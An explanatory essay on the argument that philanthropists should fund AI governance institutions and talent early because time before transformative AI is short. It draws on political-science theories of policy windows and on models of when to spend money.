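# The short-window argument for funding AI governance institutions and talent

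## The funders, the institutions and the argument from a short window

AI governance covers the rules, habits and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) defines it to include norms, laws and politics as well as formal policy, and companies as well as governments. Since the mid-2010s, a handful of philanthropic funders have paid for much of this field: university centres, think tanks, fellowships that put specialists into government offices, and research on what governments should do. One of their reasons was that if very powerful AI might come soon, and governments need years to prepare, money spent early could do more good than the same money spent later.

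### Transformative AI, timelines and governance capacity

The funders call the technology they worry about transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was then leading Open Philanthropy's move into AI, and he added some tests to make the definition less vague. AI would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would probably also qualify if it could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, at roughly what people cost. Surveillance or autonomous weapons powerful enough to cause the transition themselves would probably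 qualify too. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities. It is therefore broader than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can.

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. People tend to quote one number from it, often the median, which is the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The case for early funding has never depended on that year being soon. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of arrival within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He relied on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers who were also close friends (one was Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic), and he conceded that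 he could not expect to convince outsiders with this evidence.

Forecast dates have since moved closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. The large expert survey they cite gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years sooner than it gave a year earlier. Its median for the full automation of labour is 2116, 69 years later, so the length of the window depends a good deal on which milestone is used.

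Governance capacity means the people, organisations, knowledge and legal powers that let a government make and carry out AI policy. A ministry that wants to check a new model for dangerous abilities needs engineers who understand the tests, a legal right to see the results, and an office responsible for acting on them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) ties the need for such capacity to an "evidence dilemma", in which AI abilities advance faster than knowledge of their harms and how to prevent them, so governments have to decide before they have enough evidence.

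### The funders

Open Philanthropy, the largest of these funders, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. It has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient Giving to choose grants. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, across all causes.

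AI was a small part of that at first and is now a large one. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. These totals do not show governance funding separately.

The other funders are much smaller, though some are growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 at $400 million, compared with $60 million for Longview Philanthropy and $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding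 engineer of Skype, whose priorities include legal limits on AI development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has both given and received grants. Open Philanthropy recorded that Elon Musk gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers, and Open Philanthropy has funded it too. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, is a newcomer. The bulletin lists no AI safety spending by the foundation in 2025 and an estimated $250 million in 2026.

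The concentration of funding in one source matters more in policy than in, say, malaria nets. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published by Coefficient Giving, itself the dominant funder, argues that a policy group's donors affect who will listen to it. Right-of-centre groups do better with identifiably right-of-centre donors, and some conservative groups that might do useful work are a poor fit for Good Ventures. Many grantees also don't want one donor to supply most of their budget. The largest funder therefore cannot buy every kind of influence by giving more, however urgent it thinks the work is.

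### The argument

The short-window argument is the claim that funders should pay for AI policy work early and fast because the time in which it can matter is brief. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. There is a real chance that transformative AI arrives within the next decade or two.
2. What governments and companies do before it arrives will affect how well it goes, and some of those choices will be hard to make afterwards.
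3. Making them well takes governance capacity, which takes years to build.
4. Governments and markets will not build enough of it unprompted, and private money can help.
5. So funders should pay for AI policy work now, and quickly, without waiting to learn when transformative AI will come or what it will look like.

Winter and Bullock (2026) make a similar argument in *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. They assume that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, that governments will eventually need to oversee it, and that the institutions to do so will take years to build. They conclude that governments should build institutions, information channels and legal authorities now while holding off on heavy regulation. Turning this into advice for a foundation requires adding the premise about private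 money.

Karnofsky made the short-window argument early. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) called a 20-year window "urgent" from a philanthropist's point of view, because philanthropy had often taken a very long time to produce results when its main contribution was to help organisations and fields grow. He also thought the work was badly neglected, and the stakes high enough to outweigh a 90% chance that none of it would be relevant within 20 years. A cause with a one-in-ten chance of mattering in that period has to be more than ten times as valuable, if it does matter, to beat a cause that is certain to matter. Karnofsky believed that transformative AI met that condition. Someone who accepts the argument's dates could still decline to fund anything if they doubt the stakes, or doubt that a grant can affect them.

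The premise that the field is neglected holds up better in relative terms than in absolute ones. The field expects over $1 billion from one funder in a single year, so it is no longer as short of money as it was in 2016. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that its funding should be compared with that for other large risks, and estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change was about 20 times that on AI safety and security.

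Starting early and choosing grants quickly are also separate conclusions, and the premises support the first better than the second. Long lead times are a reason to start early. Coefficient Giving argues along these lines that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. The same post describes a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Approving a grant that quickly makes sense if a few months' delay would do more harm than a few months' extra checking would prevent, but the five steps don't establish whether it would.

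Very short timelines also undermine the argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that under the shortest credible timelines, many institutional preparations would not mature in time to be useful. If capacity takes years to build, funders need to start early, and starting too late is pointless. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2040 has good reason to found a think tank, but one who expects it in 18 months may have none. Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan for arrival within the next few years while its other AI teams spread their bets over a range of dates. It also holds that most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

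Knowing that time is short also doesn't show which policies would help. In 2020 Open Philanthropy reported that it often could not tell whether achieving a goal, such as tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe, would do good or harm in the long run, a problem it called sign uncertainty. Haste makes this problem worse, because money spent quickly on the wrong goal does damage sooner. Sign uncertainty was one reason Open Philanthropy put its early money into research, training and people more than into particular laws.

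### Two deadlines

People who write about a closing window for AI policy often mean two different things. One is the arrival of transformative AI, after which policy may come too late. The other is the end of a period in which a government is unusually ready to act on AI. In political science, "policy window" refers only to such a period of political readiness.

Political and technological windows are easily conflated. "The AI policy window is open, for now," writes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He urges Congress to act before it adjourns, which is a political deadline, and warns of a closing window to set up safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it, which is a technological one. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, also combines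 the two, citing a possible catastrophe a few years away and a brief period of public attention prompted by a new Anthropic model. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, bases its argument on the gap between fast-moving technology and regulatory processes that take years, not on politicians' attention spans.

A political opening and the arrival of transformative AI can come years apart. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* dates a political opening to 2022, before most of the seriously harmful abilities had appeared, and notes that this tempted people to regulate systems that did not yet exist. Political openings can also recur, because a government that loses interest in AI may regain it after an accident or an election. On the argument's own assumptions, a funder who misses the arrival of transformative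 AI may not get another chance.

Suppose a funder has $3 million and two proposals. One would spend six months putting ten specialists into congressional offices to help with an AI bill. The other would pay a small team for three years to work out how a regulator should inspect an AI laboratory. The funder expects transformative AI in about 15 years, but a committee is working on a bill now, and an election in eight months will probably end its interest. The congressional project is the better choice, because the research would finish too late to inform the bill and little would be lost by starting it next year.

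The slower grant is the better choice if transformative AI looks likely in five years but the party in power has ruled out AI legislation for the next three. Specialists in congressional offices would have no bill to work on, while the researchers would finish about when legislation might become possible again, with two years left. This is true even though the technology is ten years nearer than in the previous case. If it were within two years, the research would come too late as well. "Time is short" therefore doesn't tell a funder which grant to choose unless it specifies whether it means the time until transformative AI arrives or the time in which legislation is possible.

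### What the money buys

In its 2020 account, Open Philanthropy split its governance work into research and "practice and influence". Judging whether urgency changed what funders paid for requires a finer division into four kinds of work.

Placement puts a funded expert into a government office, a legislature or a think tank. The Horizon fellowship is the best-known programme of this sort. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's chief executive and president, list fellowships leading to government offices among the work they value. The money pays for a person's judgement and access, and the funder does not know in advance which decisions that person will influence.

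Advocates use campaigns, lobbying, briefings and press work to try to make politicians or the public want something. They need a target and an opportunity, and their work can be wasted if the opportunity passes.

Drafted policy is a proposal detailed enough to adopt, such as the text of a bill, a reporting rule or a testing standard. A draft can be kept until somebody needs it, though it may become outdated as the technology changes.

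Research on institutions covers how a governing body would work, including who would inspect a laboratory and what the company must hand over. It also covers which definitions belong in a statute and which ones a regulator should be able to update faster, as Winter and Bullock propose. This research is usually the slowest of the four, and its first readers are often the people who write drafts.

A single grant can span several of these categories. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who assigned it to a centre on technology and security policy. Such a centre can employ future officials, brief current ones and write papers. The word "research" is also ambiguous, because funders use it for forecasting, technical safety and surveys of AI progress as well as for the design of institutions. One critic can therefore be right that there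 is too much research while another is right that there is too little work on how a regulator would run.

### From 2016 to December 2026

- May 2016: Open Philanthropy announces that risks from advanced AI will be a major priority.
- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- 2019: Open Philanthropy makes the founding grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The Survival and Flourishing Fund starts.
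- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 2024: The European Union adopts its AI Act.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- September 2026: OpenAI calls for mandatory national AI safety requirements.
- December 2026: The year ends for which Coefficient Giving forecast over $1 billion in AI commitments.

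It is unclear whether the early grants changed what governments did after 2022, or whether much the same policies would have come anyway. It is also unclear whether the people and organisations they funded kept their influence once a hostile administration took office. A third possibility is that funders who believed time was short neglected slower work on institutions in favour of placement and advocacy. This is only a hypothesis, and it is disputed. *The bottleneck is political will not research* argues that the field needs more advocacy, not more research, though its author runs an organisation that does such advocacy and advises readers to discount the argument accordingly.

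## Political science on how policy windows open and close

The term "policy window" comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, examined why the US federal government takes up some ideas and ignores others, and scholars call his explanation the multiple streams framework. In 1993 Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones published another explanation, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Both theories are meant to explain why policy can stay the same for years and then change within months.

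### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon studied health and transport policy, and he built on the garbage can model of universities, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In their account, people in large organisations have little time and unclear aims, and they drift in and out of decisions. Problems and solutions arise separately, so someone may hold a favourite solution for years while looking for a problem to attach it to.

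Kingdon thought that Washington worked in much the same way. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, a review of the theory and its use, describe three streams that have to come together before policy changes much:

- The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to fix. Policymakers notice only a tiny fraction of them. A disaster can draw attention to one, but the attention soon moves elsewhere.
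- The policy stream holds the solutions. Specialists propose, criticise and rework them, and a workable one takes a long time to develop.
- The politics stream covers whether policymakers have the motive and the opportunity to act. It includes their beliefs, the national mood, pressure from parties and interest groups, and changes of government.

A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called this "coupling" and the people who do it "policy entrepreneurs". In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define them as individuals who put considerable time, energy and resources into changing the agenda.

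Suppose a cyberattack carried out with an AI model shuts several hospitals. A congressional aide has a bill on incident reporting that was drafted with chemical weapons in mind and has sat unused for two years, and a new committee chair wants a quick success. The aide persuades the chair that the bill is an answer to the attack. The aide is then a policy entrepreneur, despite having caused neither the attack nor the change of chair. Kingdon compared such people to "surfers waiting for the big wave", and Cairney and Jones stress that entrepreneurs can do no more than their surroundings allow.

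A drafted bill is of little use if nobody else has got used to the idea. Kingdon called the process of getting people used to an idea "softening up". Specialists on the issue object to the idea, combine it with familiar ones and work out what it would cost, until it looks feasible and fits their values. This can take years, while public attention can shift in days. Cairney (2017) concludes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that it is too late to start devising a solution once policymakers are paying attention. Even so, preparation often fails to produce change. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

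Some windows open on a known date, such as an election or the expiry of a law, which gives advocates months to prepare. Others open after accidents, which come without warning. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a campaigners' guide that relies on a summary of Kingdon, includes changes of administration, shifts in the national mood and new ways of defining a problem in its list of causes. A window closes when people believe they have fixed the problem or decide that reform is making no progress, when the crisis passes, or when a key official leaves.

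A policy window can also close because no single proposal emerges. If a funder supports ten organisations and each promotes a rival bill, they might miss an opening they could have used by agreeing on one.

### Policy monopolies and sudden change

In Baumgartner and Jones's account, a legislature can't attend to every issue at once, so it leaves most to small groups of specialists, typically a committee, an agency and the interest groups they deal with. Such a group has a policy monopoly if it controls the decisions on an issue and outsiders accept its description of what the issue is about. Baumgartner and Jones call this description the policy image. If the image makes the issue seem technical and dull, other people stay away and policy changes little.

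Opponents can break a monopoly by changing the image or by moving the issue to a different venue, another institution with the power to decide. Either change often makes the other easier. US nuclear power is the book's best-known case. Opponents presented it as a danger rather than a source of cheap electricity, and they moved the issue from a pro-industry congressional committee to the courts, state regulators and other committees. An AI policy group that gets nowhere in Congress can similarly try a state legislature.

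The theories differ over how much softening up a big change needs. In Kingdon's account, the existing policy community must first come to accept a new idea. Baumgartner and Jones allow for faster and more radical change in some cases, because the members of a new venue may have little attachment to the old policy. Cairney and Jones, who explain the difference this way, add that the two theories can be used together to interpret the same events.

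Baumgartner and Jones also expect policymakers to do too little while their attention is elsewhere, even as evidence that the policy is failing piles up. When they finally turn to the issue, they have years of neglect to make up for and may do too much. The institutions they create in such a burst of attention often last for decades and determine who takes part in later decisions, though a later burst can destroy them.

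### What budgets show

Government budgets provide the main test of punctuated equilibrium, because they record thousands of decisions in the same unit. If lawmakers adjusted each budget line in proportion to a steady flow of news, the yearly percentage changes would roughly form a bell curve. Punctuated equilibrium predicts a distribution with a taller centre and fatter tails, meaning more changes close to zero, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones.

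Researchers measure this shape with L-kurtosis. One way to calculate it is to draw many random sets of four budget changes and, for each set, subtract three times the gap between the middle two from the gap between the largest and smallest. The average result is then divided by twice the average gap between two randomly drawn changes. L-kurtosis is 0 if the changes are spread evenly over a range, 0.123 if they follow a bell curve, and close to 1 if nearly all of them are tiny and a few are huge.

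The Comparative Agendas Project, an academic effort to classify what governments do by topic, publishes a dataset of inflation-adjusted US federal spending from 1947 to 2014. Its 60 spending categories yield 3,699 annual changes, whose L-kurtosis is about 0.58, far above the figure for a bell curve. The tails of the distribution include the rise in housing assistance spending from $7.5 billion to $147 billion in 1974 and 1975.

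Annual figures could make policy change look more abrupt than it is. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, grew from $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion dollars in 2014 without a sudden leap. Such steady movement is common. About 65% of the annual changes in the dataset belong to runs of four or more years in the same direction, ignoring one-year reversals that were undone the following year. But the distribution of annual changes has nearly the same shape inside and outside these runs, with an L-kurtosis of 0.584 inside and 0.574 outside. Six of the 202 long runs of growth account for half of the percentage growth in the whole group, and all six include at least one very large annual jump.

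Spending, at least, therefore changes between policy windows too. Much of the change comes in long runs, and the runs with the largest total change also contain bursts.

Bryan Jones and two co-authors (Jones 2003) found the same shape, with a tall centre and heavy tails, in all 15 data sets they compared, which covered American budgets, other parts of the policy process, elections and stock market returns. Since stock returns have it too, the shape can't by itself prove that politicians' limited attention is the cause. A more telling result is that changes were more punctuated in institutions where decisions are harder to reach. If that holds for AI, an act of Congress should come after a longer wait than a change in an agency's guidance, and should change policy more when it comes.

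The exact mathematical form of the tails is less certain. Jones and his colleagues found that budget changes fitted a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a change larger than *x* falls in proportion to a fixed power of *x*. In 2009, *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, called the pattern a law and covered European as well as North American governments. Two members of that team later joined a paper advising caution. PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* recounts that many researchers looked for power laws because they were attracted by their simplicity. A power law forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, but other fat-tailed distributions can look nearly straight too. Workman and Thomas (2024) describe a continuing debate over whether L-kurtosis is the best measure. A funder needs only the weaker finding that very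 large changes are much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

### How well the theories stand up

The multiple streams framework is easier to apply than to test. Cairney and Michael Jones (not the Jones of punctuated equilibrium) point out that a researcher can read one book, or a couple of chapters, and produce a publishable case study without a codebook or hypotheses. They examined 41 articles, most of which Nikolaos Zahariadis, the framework's leading developer, had chosen as good examples. Few used policy theory in a sophisticated way, and some didn't show full knowledge of Kingdon's own concepts. An earlier review of 311 applications of the framework, led by Michael Jones, found that most used Kingdon superficially.

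This looseness leaves the framework open to the objection that it explains events after the fact and predicts little. A researcher can say that the streams came together if a bill passes, or that one of them wasn't ready if it fails. No outcome counts against the theory unless someone says beforehand how much attention or agreement is enough. *John W. Kingdon*, a handbook chapter on the book, calls coupling and the window potentially its most theoretically difficult elements.

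Defenders reply that the field has changed. DeLeo and colleagues point to an international network of scholars who now systematically test shared hypotheses in many countries. They found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cite the framework, and 334 described in their abstracts as applying or testing it. The yearly number of such studies rose from 19 to 59, and they covered 66 countries. This growth shows that scholars find the vocabulary useful, but it does not show that the framework predicts anything. The shared hypotheses are a better answer, because a hypothesis stated in advance can turn out to be wrong.

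Punctuated equilibrium has stronger evidence, but for a narrower claim. It predicts the overall distribution of thousands of changes, but not which of 60 budget categories will change sharply next year, or in which direction. Most tests also come from Western democracies. Budgets are also an imperfect guide to regulation, since a law requiring AI companies to get a licence could transform the industry while costing the government very little.

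Scholars have begun to apply Kingdon's framework to AI policy. In *AI Governance in the GCC States*, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) studied the national AI strategies of six Gulf countries and related policies from 2018 to 2024. They coded the documents for the problems given as reasons for adopting AI (such as dependence on oil), the solutions proposed, and references to political leadership and resources. The six governments mostly chose what they call soft regulation, meaning strategies and ethical principles with little binding law.

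This is weak evidence for the short-window argument. The study covers only strategies that governments published, so it can't compare openings that led to policy with openings that didn't. In the Gulf, according to the study, top-down plans such as Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 also drive the streams. In Washington or Brussels, a proposal has to survive competition between parties, legislators and lobbyists, and the funders' grantees are trying to influence that competition.

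### What the theories imply for a funder

Both theories give reasons to prepare well before a window opens and to maintain relationships between windows. In Kingdon's account, a proposal needs years of softening up, and a policy entrepreneur needs to know the people who will take part in the decision. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, a group that wants to change an issue's image or move it to another venue has to know which venues exist and who might listen there. Nobody can say which venue will open first, so there is a case for some presence in several, including state governments and agencies that currently show little interest in AI.

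In Kingdon's framework, all four kinds of work that AI governance funders pay for are useful, but at different times. Research on institutions and drafted policy have to come first because the policy stream develops slowly. Placement also needs a head start, since a fellow who arrives in a congressional office in the week of a crisis has no standing there. Advocacy can achieve the most once an issue has attention, though it can also help define the problem earlier. A funder who followed the framework and expected a window in three years would therefore start with the slow work. The framework gives funders no reason to neglect research on institutions, even if urgency led them to do so, as the disputed hypothesis holds.

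Research that nobody in government reads is also a poor bet. Cairney finds that successful policy entrepreneurs frame a problem, have a solution ready and exploit policymakers' motive to adopt it. A research institute may supply only the solution. Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process*, a guide for people who evaluate advocacy, notes that getting a proposal onto the short list typically takes time and many tactics. Suppose a think tank has spent three years on a licensing scheme and no window has opened. The lack of a law is weak evidence of the quality of its work. A funder would learn more by finding out whether committee staff know the scheme and consider it workable.

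A funder can also use punctuated equilibrium to argue for getting an institution's design right before the burst. If the institutions created in a burst tend to last for decades, a badly designed regulator could do damage for a long time. The tendency to overreact makes this worse for a funder who is unsure whether a given policy would help or harm. A funder can't count on a burst being reversed quickly, although budget records covering almost 20 years from more than 1,000 Texas school districts contain many large shifts that the districts reversed straight away.

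None of this shows that a grant will change policy. Descriptions of successful policy entrepreneurs leave out the people who prepared just as carefully but never got a window, and if most windows close unused, there must be many such people. Opponents also prepare, and an unexpected opening could favour industry instead. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates worried about AI risk could prepare for a crisis, gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and argues that industry has already built much of the positioning that safety advocates lack.

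Kingdon's theory was also originally about how issues reach the agenda, and later scholars extended it to decisions and their implementation. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful when a government selects one of several competing ideas and formally makes it policy, so a law that nobody can enforce would still count. Someone who funds AI policy to prevent a catastrophe needs the law to work, which depends on staff and legal powers that good timing doesn't provide.

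### "Window" in the AI debate

Funders and advocates who use "window" to mean the time left before transformative AI arrives can have a long period in mind, such as Karnofsky's 20 years. Kingdon's policy windows are usually brief, but political scientists have also studied some that stay open, such as the one for US national security policy after 2001.

The short-window argument's idea of a last window is a bigger departure, because neither Kingdon's theory nor Baumgartner and Jones's includes one. Kingdon borrowed his metaphor from space flight. Hudson's *Policy Windows* quotes an account in which a mission that misses its launch window has to wait until the alignment is right again. The wait may be long, but there will be another chance. Baumgartner and Jones likewise expect later bursts to undo the work of earlier ones.

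gabsherm offers a reason for adding one. Most campaigns deal with risks that stay about the same from year to year, so a coalition can lose a vote, regroup and try again after the next election. The risks from AI might grow too quickly for that. The essay therefore treats the "handful of policy windows" in the next few years as unusually valuable. This is a coherent argument, but its force comes from a forecast about AI. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2050 can accept everything Kingdon wrote and feel no special urgency about the next window. The number of windows is a guess as well, since neither theory says how many will open in a given period.

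People also speak of the window closing because AI is advancing faster than the institutions that govern it, but in the political theories, a worsening problem is more likely to open a window. Neglected evidence builds up until policymakers have to respond, and a visible accident can suddenly push the issue to the top of the agenda. Faster progress in AI could therefore both bring transformative AI nearer and make political openings more frequent. A funder would then have fewer years to prepare but more chances to use what was ready.

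## Timing models: when a deadline justifies spending early

A deadline is a reason to start some kinds of work early and delay others. Recruiting is more useful the earlier it starts, while a detailed plan drawn up too early may address the wrong problem. Several writers on AI risk have tried to work out which work should come first and how much a funder should spend each year.

### Which work should come first

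Philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) asks when an hour of work does the most to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's future. Ord calls the main reason to wait "nearsightedness". People who work on a distant threat may pick the wrong threat or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Someone designing an AI licensing scheme in 2014 would have had to guess which companies and training methods it should cover.

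Ord gives four reasons to start some work early:

- Course setting means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction. The sooner people correct a mistake, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. Ord's examples include a university degree and political influence.
- Growth is work that produces more labour or money later, such as recruitment and fundraising.
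- Serial depth matters when one stage has to finish before the next begins, so extra staff can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. These are guesses, but the second is easy to believe if the deadline is far off, because growth compounds. Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years, based on a survey of experts. A movement that grows by 10% a year is about 11 times as large after 25 years, but only 1.6 times as large after five.

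Ord classes political influence and advocates as general-purpose resources, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. By that standard, founding a think tank is early work, since the organisation can build a reputation and later change topic. Placement is also early work if the influence lasts, because an official who understands AI can deal with whichever bill comes up. Recruiting advocates counts as growth, which is early work too, but campaigning for a particular bill is direct work, which Ord would mostly leave until later.

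Research on institutions is harder to classify. A plan for inspecting AI laboratories is direct work, and the laboratories may change before anyone uses it. But it also has serial depth, because researchers have to work out what inspectors should measure before anyone can write sensible reporting requirements. Some institutional research is also course setting, since it can show that a popular policy would do harm. Ord allows for early research of this kind, and for research that gives a new field academic credibility.

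Ord's case for building influence first depends on having plenty of time and not yet knowing how to use it. As the deadline approaches, influence has fewer years to compound and direct work becomes easier to target. A funder who expects transformative AI within five years would need some other reason to put more money into training future officials.

### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, put the problem into equations. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and can save it or spend it on two things. "Research" means technical safety knowledge and the people who produce it. "Influence" means control over how AI develops, through anything from personal connections to laws. The model has five parts:

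1. Unspent money grows, at 20% a year to begin with and eventually at 8.5%. The funder starts with $4 billion.
2. Spending adds to the stocks of research and influence, with diminishing returns. Doubling a year's spending on research adds 1.23 times as much research, and doubling spending on influence adds 1.15 times as much influence.
3. Both stocks lose value. Research loses about 3% a year, while influence halves about every 2.8 years. Influence also becomes more expensive as competitors arrive, until a dollar buys a fiftieth of what it bought in 2015.
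4. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*. The chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well is 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))), where *S*₀ is the preparedness needed for an even chance and *l* sets how sharply the odds change around it. Extra preparedness helps most near *S*₀ and very little far from it.
5. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates and discounted by 2% a year.

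In most scenarios, the best spending rate up to 2030 was between 5% and 35% of the endowment a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending 3% at most. The best rate was highest, about 35%, if making AI safe was hard and the median arrival date was 2030. It was about 12% with medium difficulty and a median of 2040. Spending was split about equally between research and influence.

These percentages are very uncertain. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after publication. The model also largely leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which its creators call its biggest weakness. Real donors control only part of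 the money, so they have to guess how other donors will respond.

The direction of the result has better support. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* uses a simpler model, in which the best spending rate is 5% a year for the first decade if AGI is likely within ten years. If the median estimate for AGI is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years. Shorter timelines favour faster spending in both models, but their rates for short timelines differ by a factor of five or more.

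A funder doesn't need a precise forecast to use such a model. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a median AI timeline of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder who goes from near certainty in the later date to near certainty in the earlier one, and changes their spending schedule to match, improves the model's measure of success by about 40%. The opposite switch improves it by about 20%. But going from 40% to 60% confidence in the earlier date makes very little difference.

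For AI governance, the case for spending early depends heavily on how quickly influence fades. Ord counted influence as a lasting gain. If Cook and Corlouer's half-life is right, influence bought in 2019 had lost more than 60% of its value by 2023, and a funder who starts early has to keep paying to maintain it. Both his assumption and their half-life are guesses. The model also doesn't treat placement, campaigns and the design of regulators separately, so its even split between research and influence doesn't help a funder choose among them.

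Two models from October 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI developers' computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), devoting the largest constant share of computing power to safety that the budget allows cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of that work early cuts the probability much further, partly because safety work takes little computing power while AI systems are still small. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that stronger models can make later safety research more productive, and that knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Waiting, however, leaves the earlier dangers unaddressed.

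Some people doubt that money has to be spent before AGI. In the July 2026 Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that large donors should keep most of their money for a period when AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that donors could hire AI workers without today's recruitment problems.

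MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues for 30–50%. Other future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so a donor who waits may end up with more money but a smaller fraction of the total. Organisations also need time to learn what works and to earn trust. MacAskill similarly worries that giving well may depend on real-world lessons that have to be learned one after another. This is a serious problem for AI policy because legislatures still have to vote and regulators still have to earn trust, even if donors can hire a million AI researchers.

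### Discounting slow projects

Ord (2026) returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* with a simpler tool. He thinks experts disagree too much about AI for anyone to plan around a single date, and that people should use a wide probability distribution instead. His own has a median of 2038, and its middle 80% runs from 3 to 100 years away.

Let *T* be the number of years until transformative AI arrives. Suppose a project takes *d* years to produce results and is worthless if transformative AI arrives first. Its expected value is then the value it would have with no deadline, multiplied by P(*T* > *d*), the probability that transformative AI takes longer than *d* years to arrive.

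Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5, so P(*T* > 5) is 0.8 and the book keeps 80% of its value. He once assumed there wasn't time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

The discount is steeper on shorter timelines. Ord also reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It implies a 28% chance that such AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Work that produces results by January 2029, when the current term ends, therefore keeps 72% of its value. Work that produces results by January 2033 keeps 37% (100 − 28 − 35), so it has to be about 1.9 times as valuable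 (72/37) to be the better choice. Work that produces results by January 2037 keeps 24% and would have to be three times as valuable as the first.

A funder could reasonably expect some slow projects to meet that standard. Ord observes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if an option that takes five to ten years looks best before considering AI timelines, it would still be best about half the time after considering them.

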